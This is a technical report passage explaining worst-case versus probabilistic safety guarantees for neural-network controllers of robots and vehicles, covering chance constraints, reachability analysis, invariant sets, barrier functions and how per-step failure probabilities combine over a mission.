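# Probabilistic and worst-case safety guarantees for learned controllers, and how failure probability is divided over time

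## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller states

A learned controller is a rule, fitted to data or found by trial and error, that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. Many are neural networks. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained one network to set the joint positions of a humanoid robot 50 times a second and another to steer a small drone 100 times a second. Engineers cannot check such a network by reading it, so they look for a guarantee, which is a proven mathematical statement about where the machine can go while the controller is running.

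A safety guarantee for a learned controller is either worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case guarantee rules out failure if the outside influences on the machine stay within stated limits. A probabilistic guarantee allows for failure but sets an upper limit on its probability.

### The control loop and the safe set

Control theory describes a machine and its surroundings as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At step t the machine is in a state x_t, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The controller reads the state and picks a control input u_t, for instance a steering angle. A disturbance d_t acts at the same moment. The term covers whatever affects the next state and is not the controller's choice: a gust, a slippery patch, an error in a sensor. Together these three determine the next state:

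x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)

The function f, called the dynamics, represents the physics of the machine. A fixed controller computes u_t from x_t, so the starting state and the sequence of disturbances determine the entire run.

The safe set S contains the states that the machine must not leave. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, gives the lane of a self-driving car as an example. Someone has to define S before proving anything about it, and the proof covers only that definition. A car that brakes to a halt on a motorway is still in its lane, so it counts as safe if S describes only the lane.

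The example used throughout this report is a delivery vehicle steered by a neural network that makes a decision ten times a second. A mission lasts an hour, so the horizon T, the number of time steps that the guarantee covers, is 36,000. A mission fails if the vehicle leaves the safe set at any step. The operator accepts one failed mission in 1,000, so the failure budget ε is 0.001.

### The two guarantees as formulas

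The worst-case guarantee needs a set D of disturbances, for example every crosswind up to some speed:

x_t ∈ S for every t = 0, …, T, whatever the values of d_0, …, d_{T−1} in D

The formula means that no sequence of disturbances from D, even one chosen by an adversary, can push the vehicle out of the safe set. It contains no probability, so a single sequence that pushed the vehicle out would disprove it. Proofs usually use a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave under any allowed disturbance.

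The probabilistic guarantee replaces the set D with a probability distribution over disturbances:

P(x_t ∈ S for every t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − ε

Under this guarantee, the vehicle stays in the safe set from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − ε, here 99.9%. The guarantee allows for sequences of disturbances that drive the vehicle out of the set, as long as their total probability is at most 0.001.

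The choice between a worst-case and a probabilistic guarantee depends partly on the noise. Worst-case methods assume that disturbances have a known bound. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption can be restrictive and that the resulting controllers can be overly cautious, whereas a probabilistic requirement also handles unbounded noise. The standard example is noise that follows a bell curve, which gives errors of any size some probability. No controller can give a worst-case guarantee under unbounded noise. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds that such noise drives the system out of the safe set in finite time with probability 1. In that setting, a probability of safety is meaningful only over a finite horizon, so a vehicle could be 99.9%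 safe for an hour but not forever.

### Three readings of "safe with probability 99.9%"

The formula above puts "for every t" inside the probability. Moving those words outside produces a much weaker requirement, and engineers use both. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. It is called joint if it covers all steps together and individual if it covers one step. Brunke and colleagues' review defines the individual kind, with a probability p for each constraint at each time step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also calls the joint kind "mission-wide", which is perhaps the clearer term.

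A guarantee can hold from every starting state in the safe set, or only on average over the states in which the machine usually starts. The table applies each reading to the delivery vehicle.

| Reading of "99.9% safe" | Requirement | What it permits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At each step | P(x_t ∈ S) ≥ 0.999, separately for each t | Up to 36 unsafe steps per mission on average |
| Over the whole run, from any start | P(x_t ∈ S for every t) ≥ 0.999 for each x_0 in S | One failed mission in 1,000, wherever missions begin |
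| Over the whole run, averaged over starts | The same probability, with x_0 random | One failed mission in 1,000 over the usual mix of starts, but possibly every mission from a rare start |

The per-step and whole-run readings can imply very different failure rates. Suppose that the vehicle has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps. The first failure then comes after an average of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and the chance of completing the hour without one is 0.999 to the power 36,000, or about 2 in 10^16. If instead one mission in 1,000 is unsafe at every step and the rest are safe throughout, each step is still 99.9% safe, and so is the whole run. An individual chance constraint at 99.9% is therefore compatible with a mission failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic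 Systems* (2025) makes the same objection to controllers that constrain each predicted time point separately.

Individual constraints remain popular because joint ones are hard to compute. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains that checking a joint constraint requires integrating over many dimensions, and instead uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This approach is sound as long as the failure probability allowed at each step is small enough. Splitting the delivery vehicle's failure budget of 0.001 equally over 36,000 steps allows each step a failure probability of one in 36 million.

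An average failure rate over all starting states can hide a much higher rate from some of them. Suppose that 1% of missions start on a wet ramp, 10% of those fail, and no others do. The average failure rate is 0.1%, exactly on budget, but the rate at a depot where every mission starts on a wet ramp is 10%. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by bounding the failure probability from the worst starting state in a region and mapping the regions where that bound is acceptably low. The 2025 definition by Mestres and colleagues also covers every starting state in the safe set. The 2026 work on the humanoid and the drone uses the average instead, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error.

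*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) gives a probabilistic guarantee even when the system has no random noise. In its main example, three simulated cars must avoid one another. Without noise, each starting state is either safe or unsafe every time, so a car that fails from one state will fail again from that state under the same controller. ε is the share of unsafe states among those that the method certifies. "99.9% safe" here means that 99.9% of the certified starting states are safe.

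*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular is a limit on expected total cost, such as the expected number of unsafe steps in a mission. Keeping that number at or below 0.001 also keeps the mission failure rate at or below 0.001, but limiting the failure rate does not limit the expected number of unsafe steps to the same value. If one mission in 1,000 leaves the safe set at the start and never returns, the failure rate is 0.001, but the average is about 36 unsafe steps per mission.

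The distinction matters in practice because a run yields only a single yes or no at its end, which makes whole-run safety awkward to train on. Mestres and colleagues found that this signal tended to stall learning on their robots. They trained instead on a cumulative cost, chosen so that meeting its limit implies the whole-run requirement, up to a small correction. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of their theorems, including the required number of rollouts (complete recorded or simulated runs). The robots violated their safety limits less often than those under standard training. This is evidence that the method is good, but it does not prove a value of ε for either robot.

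### What the probability is over

A probability of failure requires something to be random, and three things can be. The noise in d_t takes a new value at every step, 36,000 times in a mission. An unknown but fixed fact, such as the vehicle's true dynamics or the weight of its load, keeps a single value. Engineers who compute a guarantee from calibration data draw those data once, before the first mission.

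*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) models noise and fixed unknowns separately. Small disturbances vary from step to step, while unknown parameters, such as the mass of a payload that a robot has just grasped, stay constant for the whole episode and so correlate the errors across steps. Suppose the delivery vehicle drifts sideways by typically one millimetre per step and nothing corrects it. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and after an hour (36,000 steps) the typical total is √36,000 millimetres, about 19 centimetres. If the error is the same at every step, the total is 36 metres. A real controller corrects most of this drift, but a calculation that treats a fixed error as independent noise will still understate the danger. Lew and colleagues criticise an earlier method on these grounds.

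Facts that stay the same from one mission to the next, such as how well the brakes work, also link the missions' outcomes. "One failure in 1,000 missions" might mean that about one mission in 1,000 fails because of a run of gusts. It might also mean a one in 1,000 chance that the engineers have misjudged the brakes, in which case every mission fails. Either way, a single mission has a failure probability of 0.001, but an insurer or the operator of a fleet would hardly regard the two as the same risk.

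For some fixed facts nobody has a defensible probability to offer. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, take the case of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without information on which values are likelier, they see no logical basis for treating the mass as random, and the usual course is to require safety for every mass in the interval. This produces a hybrid of the two guarantees:

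P(x_t ∈ S for every t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − ε, for every mass between 950 and 1,050 kg

The guarantee also depends on whether one assumes that the car's mass is unknown but fixed, or lets an adversary choose a new value at every step. The second assumption is often mathematically convenient, but it makes the guarantee more cautious than the physics requires, because it covers a car that gains and loses 100 kilograms ten times a second.

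### Why there are two numbers

Calibration data bring in a second probability. If engineers knew the distribution of the disturbances, or at least its mean and variance, they could calculate a bound on the failure probability outright. Usually they have a finite sample, and a sample can mislead. A hundred recorded runs might all come from calm days. The bound then takes this form:

P_data( P(x_t ∈ S for every t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − β

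The inner probability is over what happens to the vehicle in operation, and the outer one, P_data, is over the draw of the calibration data. Lin and Bansal interpret β as the probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample, for which the stated ε is false. The confidence level is 1 − β.

"Failure probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − β" contains two numbers because the data used for certification may be unrepresentative, and a mission may later fail even if the certificate is true. Suppose ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and 100 teams each collect their own data and certify their own vehicle. On average, at least 99 teams will hold a true certificate, meaning that their vehicle has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each mission. Perhaps one team will hold a false certificate. Its vehicle may fail once in 900 missions or on every mission, because β doesn't limit how wrong the bound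 can be, and flying more missions with the same certificate doesn't correct the error. Combining both risks into a single bound requires assuming that a vehicle with a false certificate always fails, which gives 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or eleven times ε.

The remedy is to make β tiny, which is often easy with enough data. Lin and Bansal set it to 10^−16, which is negligible in practice. β needs more care when a method certifies each step separately, because each step then lowers the guaranteed confidence as well as the guaranteed probability of safety. In a simulation of a four-legged robot over 20 steps, the 2025 study by Mestres and colleagues allowed each step a failure probability of 0.1 and, for the methods that rely on samples, a β of 0.01. This guarantees a safety probability of only about 0.12 for the whole run, at a confidence of 0.8, though the simulated robot did far better.

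The horizon in the formula may be much shorter than the mission. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) gives a bound with both numbers on the probability of any violation "over the horizon", where the horizon is how far the controller looks ahead when it makes one of the many plans in a mission.

### What changes when ε is above zero

If ε is zero, the delivery vehicle may have no acceptable controller, or only one that barely moves it. Tolerating a little risk can make a large difference. In the three-car problem, Lin and Bansal lowered the certified level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974%, and the volume of starting states they could certify grew by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81. The permitted share of unsafe starts rose 26-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what happens after an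 unsafe start.

The budget also changes which controller is optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-step problem that has two actions. The first has zero cost and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the required safety probability is at least 25%, the policy with the lowest average cost picks each action with equal probability and is safe exactly 25% of the time, although always picking the second action would raise this to 50%. Every safe run still has a cost of 1, because only the second action can end safely. In the paper's larger example, a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6, and the standard method sometimes abandoned the delivery because failing had a lower cost.

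Schmid and colleagues consider this tolerable where a violation is reversible, such as an office reaching 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer. It makes no sense for an airliner, because saving fuel is irrelevant if the plane crashes. They propose counting only the cost of safe runs, which removes the incentive to fail but still allows the permitted failures. For the delivery vehicle, as for learned controllers in general, the question is what an operator gains and gives up by raising ε from zero to 0.001.

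## Worst-case guarantees and what they cost

If ε is zero, the operator of the delivery vehicle needs a proof that covers every sequence of disturbances in the set D. There are infinitely many such sequences, so they cannot all be simulated, and the proof has to handle whole sets of states at once. Engineers do this by computing every state the vehicle can reach, finding a robust invariant set, or checking a barrier function.

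### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis begins with a box of starting states, such as every position within ten centimetres of a depot gate and every speed up to one metre per second. Software uses the dynamics f, the network and the set D to compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could occupy one step later, and repeats this up to step T. If all the sets lie inside S, no disturbance in D can cause a failure within the horizon.

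The exact reachable set of a system steered by a neural network is intractable to compute. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore compute a larger set that certainly contains it. Their software brackets the closed loop G, meaning the network and the dynamics together, between two linear functions that are valid for every state x in the current box:

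Ψx + a ≤ G(x) ≤ Φx + b

The smallest value of the lower function and the largest value of the upper one are easy to find, and they give the edges of the next box.

That box is nearly always too big, and the excess grows with each step. Suppose the vehicle is up to one metre to either side of its line, and at each step the controller steers back by half the offset. After one step the true range is ±0.5 metres, but software that treats the offset and the correction as unrelated adds their ranges and gets ±1.5 metres. After ten steps the true range is about ±1 millimetre and the computed one is about ±58 metres. Linear bounds avoid much of this error because they track how the correction depends on the offset. Bounding many steps in one calculation also helps, as does splitting the starting box into smaller boxes, but both take more computing time.

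If a computed set crosses the edge of S, the result is inconclusive, because the controller may really fail or the computed set may just be larger than the true one. Large networks make this outcome more likely. Nath and colleagues found that bigger controllers followed their training data more closely and had smaller true reachable sets, but larger computed ones. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

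The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such software on complete control loops. In the 2026 round, four tools attempted twelve problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows four of the problems.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved safety, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
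| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | One tool needed 33 seconds and another 58 minutes; a third was inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking under a speed limit that varies with distance | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool succeeded, in 227 seconds, after shrinking the starting box to 40% of its width in each dimension |

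In the docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set exploded in size. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the computed sets more conservative. The delivery vehicle's mission has 72 times as many steps as the cart's run. Progress between rounds was modest, since the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, some of them faster.

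Training can make a controller easier to verify. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Finding a robust invariant set

A robust invariant set removes the need to follow all 36,000 steps. Write π(x) for the controller's output in state x. A set R inside S is robustly invariant if

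f(x, π(x), d) ∈ R for every x in R and every d in D

A vehicle that starts in R is still in R after one step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, so checking a single step is enough to show that it stays in R over any time horizon.

Suppose the controller removes a tenth of the sideways offset e at each step, and a disturbance of at most w then acts:

e_{t+1} = 0.9·e_t + d_t, with |d_t| ≤ w

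The interval from −10w to 10w is invariant, because 0.9 × 10w + w = 10w. If w is one centimetre, a vehicle that starts within ten centimetres of its line stays within ten centimetres however long it runs.

In general, the search for R starts with all of S and deletes each state from which some disturbance can take the system out of the set. It repeats this on the remaining states until no more need to be deleted. The result is the largest robust invariant set for that controller. If this set is empty, the controller has no unlimited guarantee from any starting state. The search may also never finish, and each round of deletion can make the shape of the set more complicated.

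*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a related set, the states from which some permitted sequence of control inputs can satisfy the constraints forever. The systems combine a nominal physical model with a neural network that corrects it, and the paper approximates the set from inside and outside. The inner approximation is safe to use because it contains only states in the true set, and the outer one shows how much the inner one might miss. An earlier method divided the state space into cells and solved optimisation problems with some whole-number variables. Ye and colleagues object that this scales poorly to larger networks and works only for piecewise-linear ones. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 cells per dimension, two variables need 10,000 cells and six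 need a trillion.

### Checking a barrier function

Engineers can also guess an invariant set and then check it. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state, and it has to meet these conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) < 0 at every state outside S;
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), d)) ≥ 0 for every d in D.

The states where B is at least zero then form a robust invariant set.

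B is hard to find. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a cycle in which B is a neural network. Engineers train it on sampled states, and a solver that has the full equations of the system then searches for any state that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, training resumes with that state added to the examples. The cycle ends when the solver proves that no such state exists, which means the conditions hold everywhere. Failure to reach a proof doesn't show that the vehicle is unsafe, since a different B might have worked. For systems with random disturbances, similar functions bound the probability of failure.

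The solver's check is essential. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function that was meant to override unsafe steering commands. Its training had enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states, and just 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

Current verifiers can handle very large networks in isolation, but the certificates they check for control systems are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition's control certificates had between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and at most six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems in a set testing barrier-style certificates, half of which were valid. Two tools solved all 80 problems in another set about the stability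 of a small flying robot, and no other tool proved any of that set's 68 true properties.

The gap arises because a proof about an image classifier usually concerns small changes to one picture, whereas a certificate must hold at every state in a region, and the check must also include the dynamics and the controller. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for another family of certificates. Detailed versions grow with the number of neurons, while versions that reduce the network to a single number scale better but are more conservative. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up verification with GPUs but still calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge.

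### The price of assuming the worst

Worst-case guarantees also leave a vehicle less room to move. Suppose nothing corrects the vehicle's sideways drift, and each step adds a disturbance of at most w to the left or right. The worst-case drift after T steps is Tw, which occurs when every disturbance has size w and pushes in the same direction.

For independent disturbances that average zero, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random quantities, states that

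P(|d_0 + … + d_{T−1}| > r) ≤ 2·exp(−r² / (2Tw²))

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for r gives the drift that the vehicle exceeds with probability at most ε:

r = w·√(2T ln(2/ε))

| Steps | Worst case | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10w | 12w | 21w |
| 100 | 100w | 39w | 65w |
| 36,000 | 36,000w | 740w | 1,242w |

The worst-case bound grows in proportion to T and the probabilistic bound in proportion to √T, so accepting a small ε reduces the margin by a larger factor on longer runs. Over an hour, a failure budget of ε = 10⁻³ reduces the margin by a factor of 49. Making ε a million times smaller widens that reduced margin by only about two-thirds. The probabilistic bound falls below the worst case only after about 15 steps at ε = 10⁻³, and only after about 43 steps at ε = 10⁻⁹.

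This smaller bound depends on the disturbances being independent. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average value of e^{λ·drift} for a positive number λ. If the disturbances are independent, this average is the product of T separate averages, each at most e^{λ²w²/2}. Otherwise, it may not factor this way and can be far larger. An error of size w that never changes direction, like the constant sideways error described earlier, adds up to 100w after 100 steps, even if left and right were equally likely at the start. An adversary who chooses the disturbances can produce the same drift, so no bound below Tw is valid in that case.

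Real disturbances often lie between these extremes. Suppose that each gust lasts one second, or ten steps, and that separate gusts are independent. A 100-step run then contains ten independent pushes of up to 10w each. The formula gives a bound of 123w, which is looser than the worst-case bound of 100w. Over an hour there are 3,600 gusts, and the formula gives about 2,340w, roughly one-fifteenth of the worst-case 36,000w.

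How the two bounds compare depends on feedback as much as on correlation. The controller that removes a tenth of the offset at each step keeps the vehicle within 10w for ever, even in the worst case. If the disturbances are independent, the same kind of probabilistic calculation, with the failure budget of 0.001 split equally over 36,000 steps, gives 14w, so the operator gains nothing by accepting a risk. If the controller removes only a hundredth of the offset at each step, the worst-case bound is 100w and the probabilistic bound is about 43w. Probabilistic bounds are therefore most useful for errors that build up over many independent steps before the controller removes them.

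### Predictive control inside a tube

A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. To allow for disturbances, engineers surround the undisturbed path with a tube and keep the whole tube inside the safe set. A worst-case tube contains the real path for every disturbance in D, while a probabilistic tube contains the whole path with probability at least 1 − ε.

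*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* uses a probabilistic tube. At each step, the controller also simulates a copy of the machine with the same control inputs but no disturbances. It enlarges every obstacle by the tube's radius and keeps the copy clear of the enlarged obstacles. An ordinary planner can handle the constraint on the copy because it involves no probability.

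The radius depends on L, the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states under the same input. If L is 1, the radius is

r = σ·√(T(c₁n + c₂ ln(1/ε)))

Here σ measures the size of the noise, n is the number of state variables, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. This has the same √T and √ln(1/ε) as the drift formula. If L is below 1, disturbances fade and the radius grows only with about the square root of ln T. Disturbances grow exponentially if L is above 1, so designers first add a stabilising controller to bring L below 1.

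The method was tested in simulation on a wheeled robot over 30 steps and on a planar quadrotor over 2,000 one-millisecond steps, both with Gaussian noise and ε = 0.001. All 1,000 runs of each machine were safe. This is weak evidence about ε, because a machine with a 0.001 probability of failure per run would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs safely. The guarantee comes from the proof, which requires correct values of L and σ. A tight radius also matters because, for ε below 10⁻⁴, an earlier formula could enlarge the obstacles until they blocked every path.

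### A million simulations and one reachable set

Nath and colleagues compared reachability analysis with random simulation for motion planners. Their planners were generative models, some with millions of parameters, that propose a path from an image or a written instruction. Such models are far too large for reachability software, so the team trained a tracking controller of at most 100 neurons to follow any proposed path and verified that instead. With the path held fixed, they computed the reachable set of the machine and controller together over 100 steps, for all starting states in a box and all disturbances up to a stated size.

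The comparison with simulation used a planar quadcopter that had to fly past an obstacle. The team ran a million random simulations of a 100-step flight and found seven collisions. A single reachability calculation also revealed a possible collision, because the computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle. But the computed set is larger than the true one, so only the simulations confirmed that collisions occur.

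A smaller simulation campaign would probably have missed the problem. At seven failures per million, 1,000 runs have a 99.3% chance of containing no collision, and even 100,000 runs have about a 50% chance. The million runs also gave an estimate of how rare the collisions are, which the reachable set can't provide. For one five-second flight, seven in a million is far below the delivery vehicle's failure budget of 0.001. But an hour of such flights would include 720 of them, and their combined failure probability would be about 0.005, five times the budget. Both probabilities depend on how the simulations drew the starting states and disturbances.

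The team used reachability analysis to check the paths the planners proposed. They discarded any path whose reachable set touched an obstacle or missed the goal, and stored the rest in a library. In operation, the machine followed the stored path closest to the planner's latest proposal. For one set of starting states, 78.5% of 126 paths from one planner were safe when flown directly, and 94.4% with the tracking controller. Under the model, the library's paths were safe from every starting state in the set. However, verifying a five-second flight of a quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes, and the machine could follow only paths that the team had verified in advance.

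### What a worst-case proof leaves out

No bounded set D contains every value of unbounded noise. Engineers can cut the noise off at some limit and prove safety below it, but the chance of exceeding the limit then counts as a failure probability. Suppose each disturbance follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To keep the chance that any disturbance exceeds the limit during the delivery vehicle's mission below 0.001, the limit must be about 5.6σ. The resulting guarantee is valid but only probabilistic, and it still requires a worst-case margin. If nothing corrects the drift, that margin is about 200,000σ after an hour, while calculating directly with independent bell-curve noise gives about 620σ.

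Even when disturbances are bounded, the proof covers only those in the chosen set D. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a pilot receives an instruction to climb or descend every second to avoid another plane. The pilot may respond more or less strongly, so the pilot's acceleration acts as a disturbance. For one initial rate of climb, two tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the planes closer together.

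A proof also covers only its model of the machine. In the competition's pendulum problem, three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum met its requirement. The fourth tool modelled the same network as responding continuously and found a run that failed. The flying robot in the stability problems is modelled even less directly, by a neural network trained to imitate the equations of a quadrotor. Any difference between a model and the real machine can cause failures that the proof doesn't count, so some of the risk remains in the assumptions.

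Verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-place tool, a count that includes claims of a violation without a valid example. The second-place tool gave no incorrect answers, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real controller rounds its numbers, which can change the result when a property only just holds. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require each tool to produce a proof whenever it reports that a property holds.

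## How per-step failure probabilities add up

Many methods bound the probability of failure at each time step, but the operator of the delivery vehicle has a limit for the whole hour. Engineers therefore need a rule for combining 36,000 small probabilities into one. Their sum is never less than the true risk, but it can be many times greater.

### The union bound

Let F_t be the event that the vehicle is outside the safe set at step t. It starts inside, so only steps 1 to T matter. If P(F_t) is at most δ_t for each step, the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, gives

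P(any failure) ≤ P(F_1) + … + P(F_T) ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_T

We can prove the bound by counting the unsafe steps in each run. This count is at least one if the run fails and zero otherwise, so its average over all runs is at least the share of runs that fail. That average is also the sum of the P(F_t), because averages add whether or not the events are related. The bound therefore holds for independent gusts, for gusts that last a minute and for a fault that persists all day.

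According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, engineers have historically handled a joint chance constraint by replacing the single constraint over T steps with T individual ones, each with a smaller permitted risk. The permitted risk may differ from step to step. If it is divided equally, each step of the delivery vehicle's mission has a permitted risk of one in 36 million (about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸), as worked out earlier.

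A risk of one in 1,000 per step is worthless by comparison. The sum is 36, and any probability is below 36.

### The product bound

Suppose the engineers know something different: of the runs that have been safe so far, at most a fraction δ leave the safe set at the next step. Then at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs survive the first step, at least 1 − δ of those survive the second, and so on:

P(no failure) ≥ (1 − δ)^T

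The steps need not be independent, but δ must limit the risk among the runs that are still safe. A limit on P(F_t), which is a share of all runs, is not enough. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − ε gives the largest δ that keeps to the budget:

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^{1/T}

For the delivery vehicle this is 2.779 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.778 × 10⁻⁸ from the union bound. The two values are close because (1 − δ)^T equals 1 − Tδ plus a correction of at most (Tδ)²/2, which is tiny when Tδ is small. The difference grows with Tδ.

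| Per-step risk δ | Union bound on mission failure, Tδ | Product bound on mission failure, 1 − (1 − δ)^T |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 10⁻³ | 36 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At Tδ = 1, the union bound no longer guarantees anything, while the product bound still guarantees a 37% chance of a safe mission. No operator would accept a vehicle with so low a guarantee, so this difference rarely matters for safety budgets. The more important difference is what engineers must know about δ to use each bound.

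### Counting only the first failure

Every failed mission has exactly one first failure. Let q_t be the probability that the vehicle is safe through step t − 1 and outside the safe set at step t. First failures at two different steps cannot happen in the same mission, so their probabilities add exactly:

P(any failure) = q_1 + … + q_T

Now let r_t be the probability of failing at step t given that all earlier steps were safe. Then

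q_t = (1 − r_1) × … × (1 − r_{t−1}) × r_t

and the sum of the q_t equals 1 − (1 − r_1) × … × (1 − r_T). If every r_t is at most δ, this gives the product bound. The union bound follows as well, because a first failure at step t is also a failure at step t, so q_t ≤ P(F_t).

The union bound can overestimate the failure probability because it counts every unsafe step separately, even when the steps belong to the same failure. If the vehicle slides off the road and stays there for ten seconds, the union bound counts 100 unsafe steps, while the exact formula counts one.

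Engineers seldom use the exact formula directly because r_t is hard to calculate. It depends on the distribution of the vehicle's position across the runs that are still safe. If that distribution starts as a bell curve, it stops being one once the runs that hit an obstacle are excluded, and its shape gets more complicated with every step.

### Failures that exclude each other and failures that cluster

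Suppose the vehicle has a 5% chance of being outside its lane at each of ten steps. The chance that it is outside the lane at least once depends on the cause.

| Cause | True probability of any failure | Sum of the ten probabilities | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate arm swings out once, at a random step, and half the time knocks the vehicle out of its lane for that step only | 50% | 50% | 40% |
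| Independent gusts, each affecting one step | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Ice on 5% of days, which keeps the vehicle out of its lane for all ten steps | 5% | 50% | 40% |

The union bound is exact for the gate arm because two failures never occur in the same run. With ice, the bound is ten times the actual failure probability.

The last column shows the result of putting the plain 5% into the product formula. For the gate arm, this result is too low to be a safe bound. After nine safe steps, the arm is more likely to be still to come, so the chance of failing at the tenth step rises from 5% to 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. Using 9.1% as δ gives a valid bound of 61%.

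In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) measured the effect of clustering on simulated robots steering past obstacles. They estimated each path's true collision probability by simulating many runs, then compared it with the results of formulas that combine the collision probabilities at separate points along the path. For one simple robot in two dimensions, the simulations gave about 1.0%. Adding the separate probabilities gave 22.7%, and multiplying the chances of survival as if they were independent gave 20.4%. Approximating the first-failure formula by replacing the true distribution of the surviving runs with a bell curve gave 2.0%.

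The errors are so large because a robot that is too close to a wall at one point is usually too close at the next. Adding more points to the same path increases the errors. Each point has at least some minimum collision probability, so the sum grows without limit and the independent formula tends to 1, whatever the true risk. Similarly, if the delivery vehicle's engineers doubled its decision rate to 20 per second, the route and the physical danger might hardly change, but the union bound would roughly double.

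Using fewer points is also risky because the robot may hit something between them. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that, for this reason, none of these formulas is a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the collision probability of the continuous path. A vehicle that moves at ten metres per second and makes ten decisions a second travels a metre between checks. A per-step guarantee covers that metre only if the safe set includes enough margin.

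Ignoring collisions that occur between time steps, the union bound never understates the risk, whereas the formula that assumes steps are independent can. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) therefore keeps the union bound and reduces its excess caution by moving risk from one step to another.

Overestimating the risk may also widen the safety margin only a little. Janson and colleagues point out that the tails of a bell curve fall off so fast that reducing a one-sided risk from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only about 20% more distance. For the delivery vehicle, a single step with a risk of 0.001 needs a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, and one with a risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ needs 5.4. Dividing the budget by 36,000 therefore widens the margin by about three-quarters. The wider margin may be acceptable on an open road, but it can block the only route in a narrow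 street.

### Probabilistic control barrier functions

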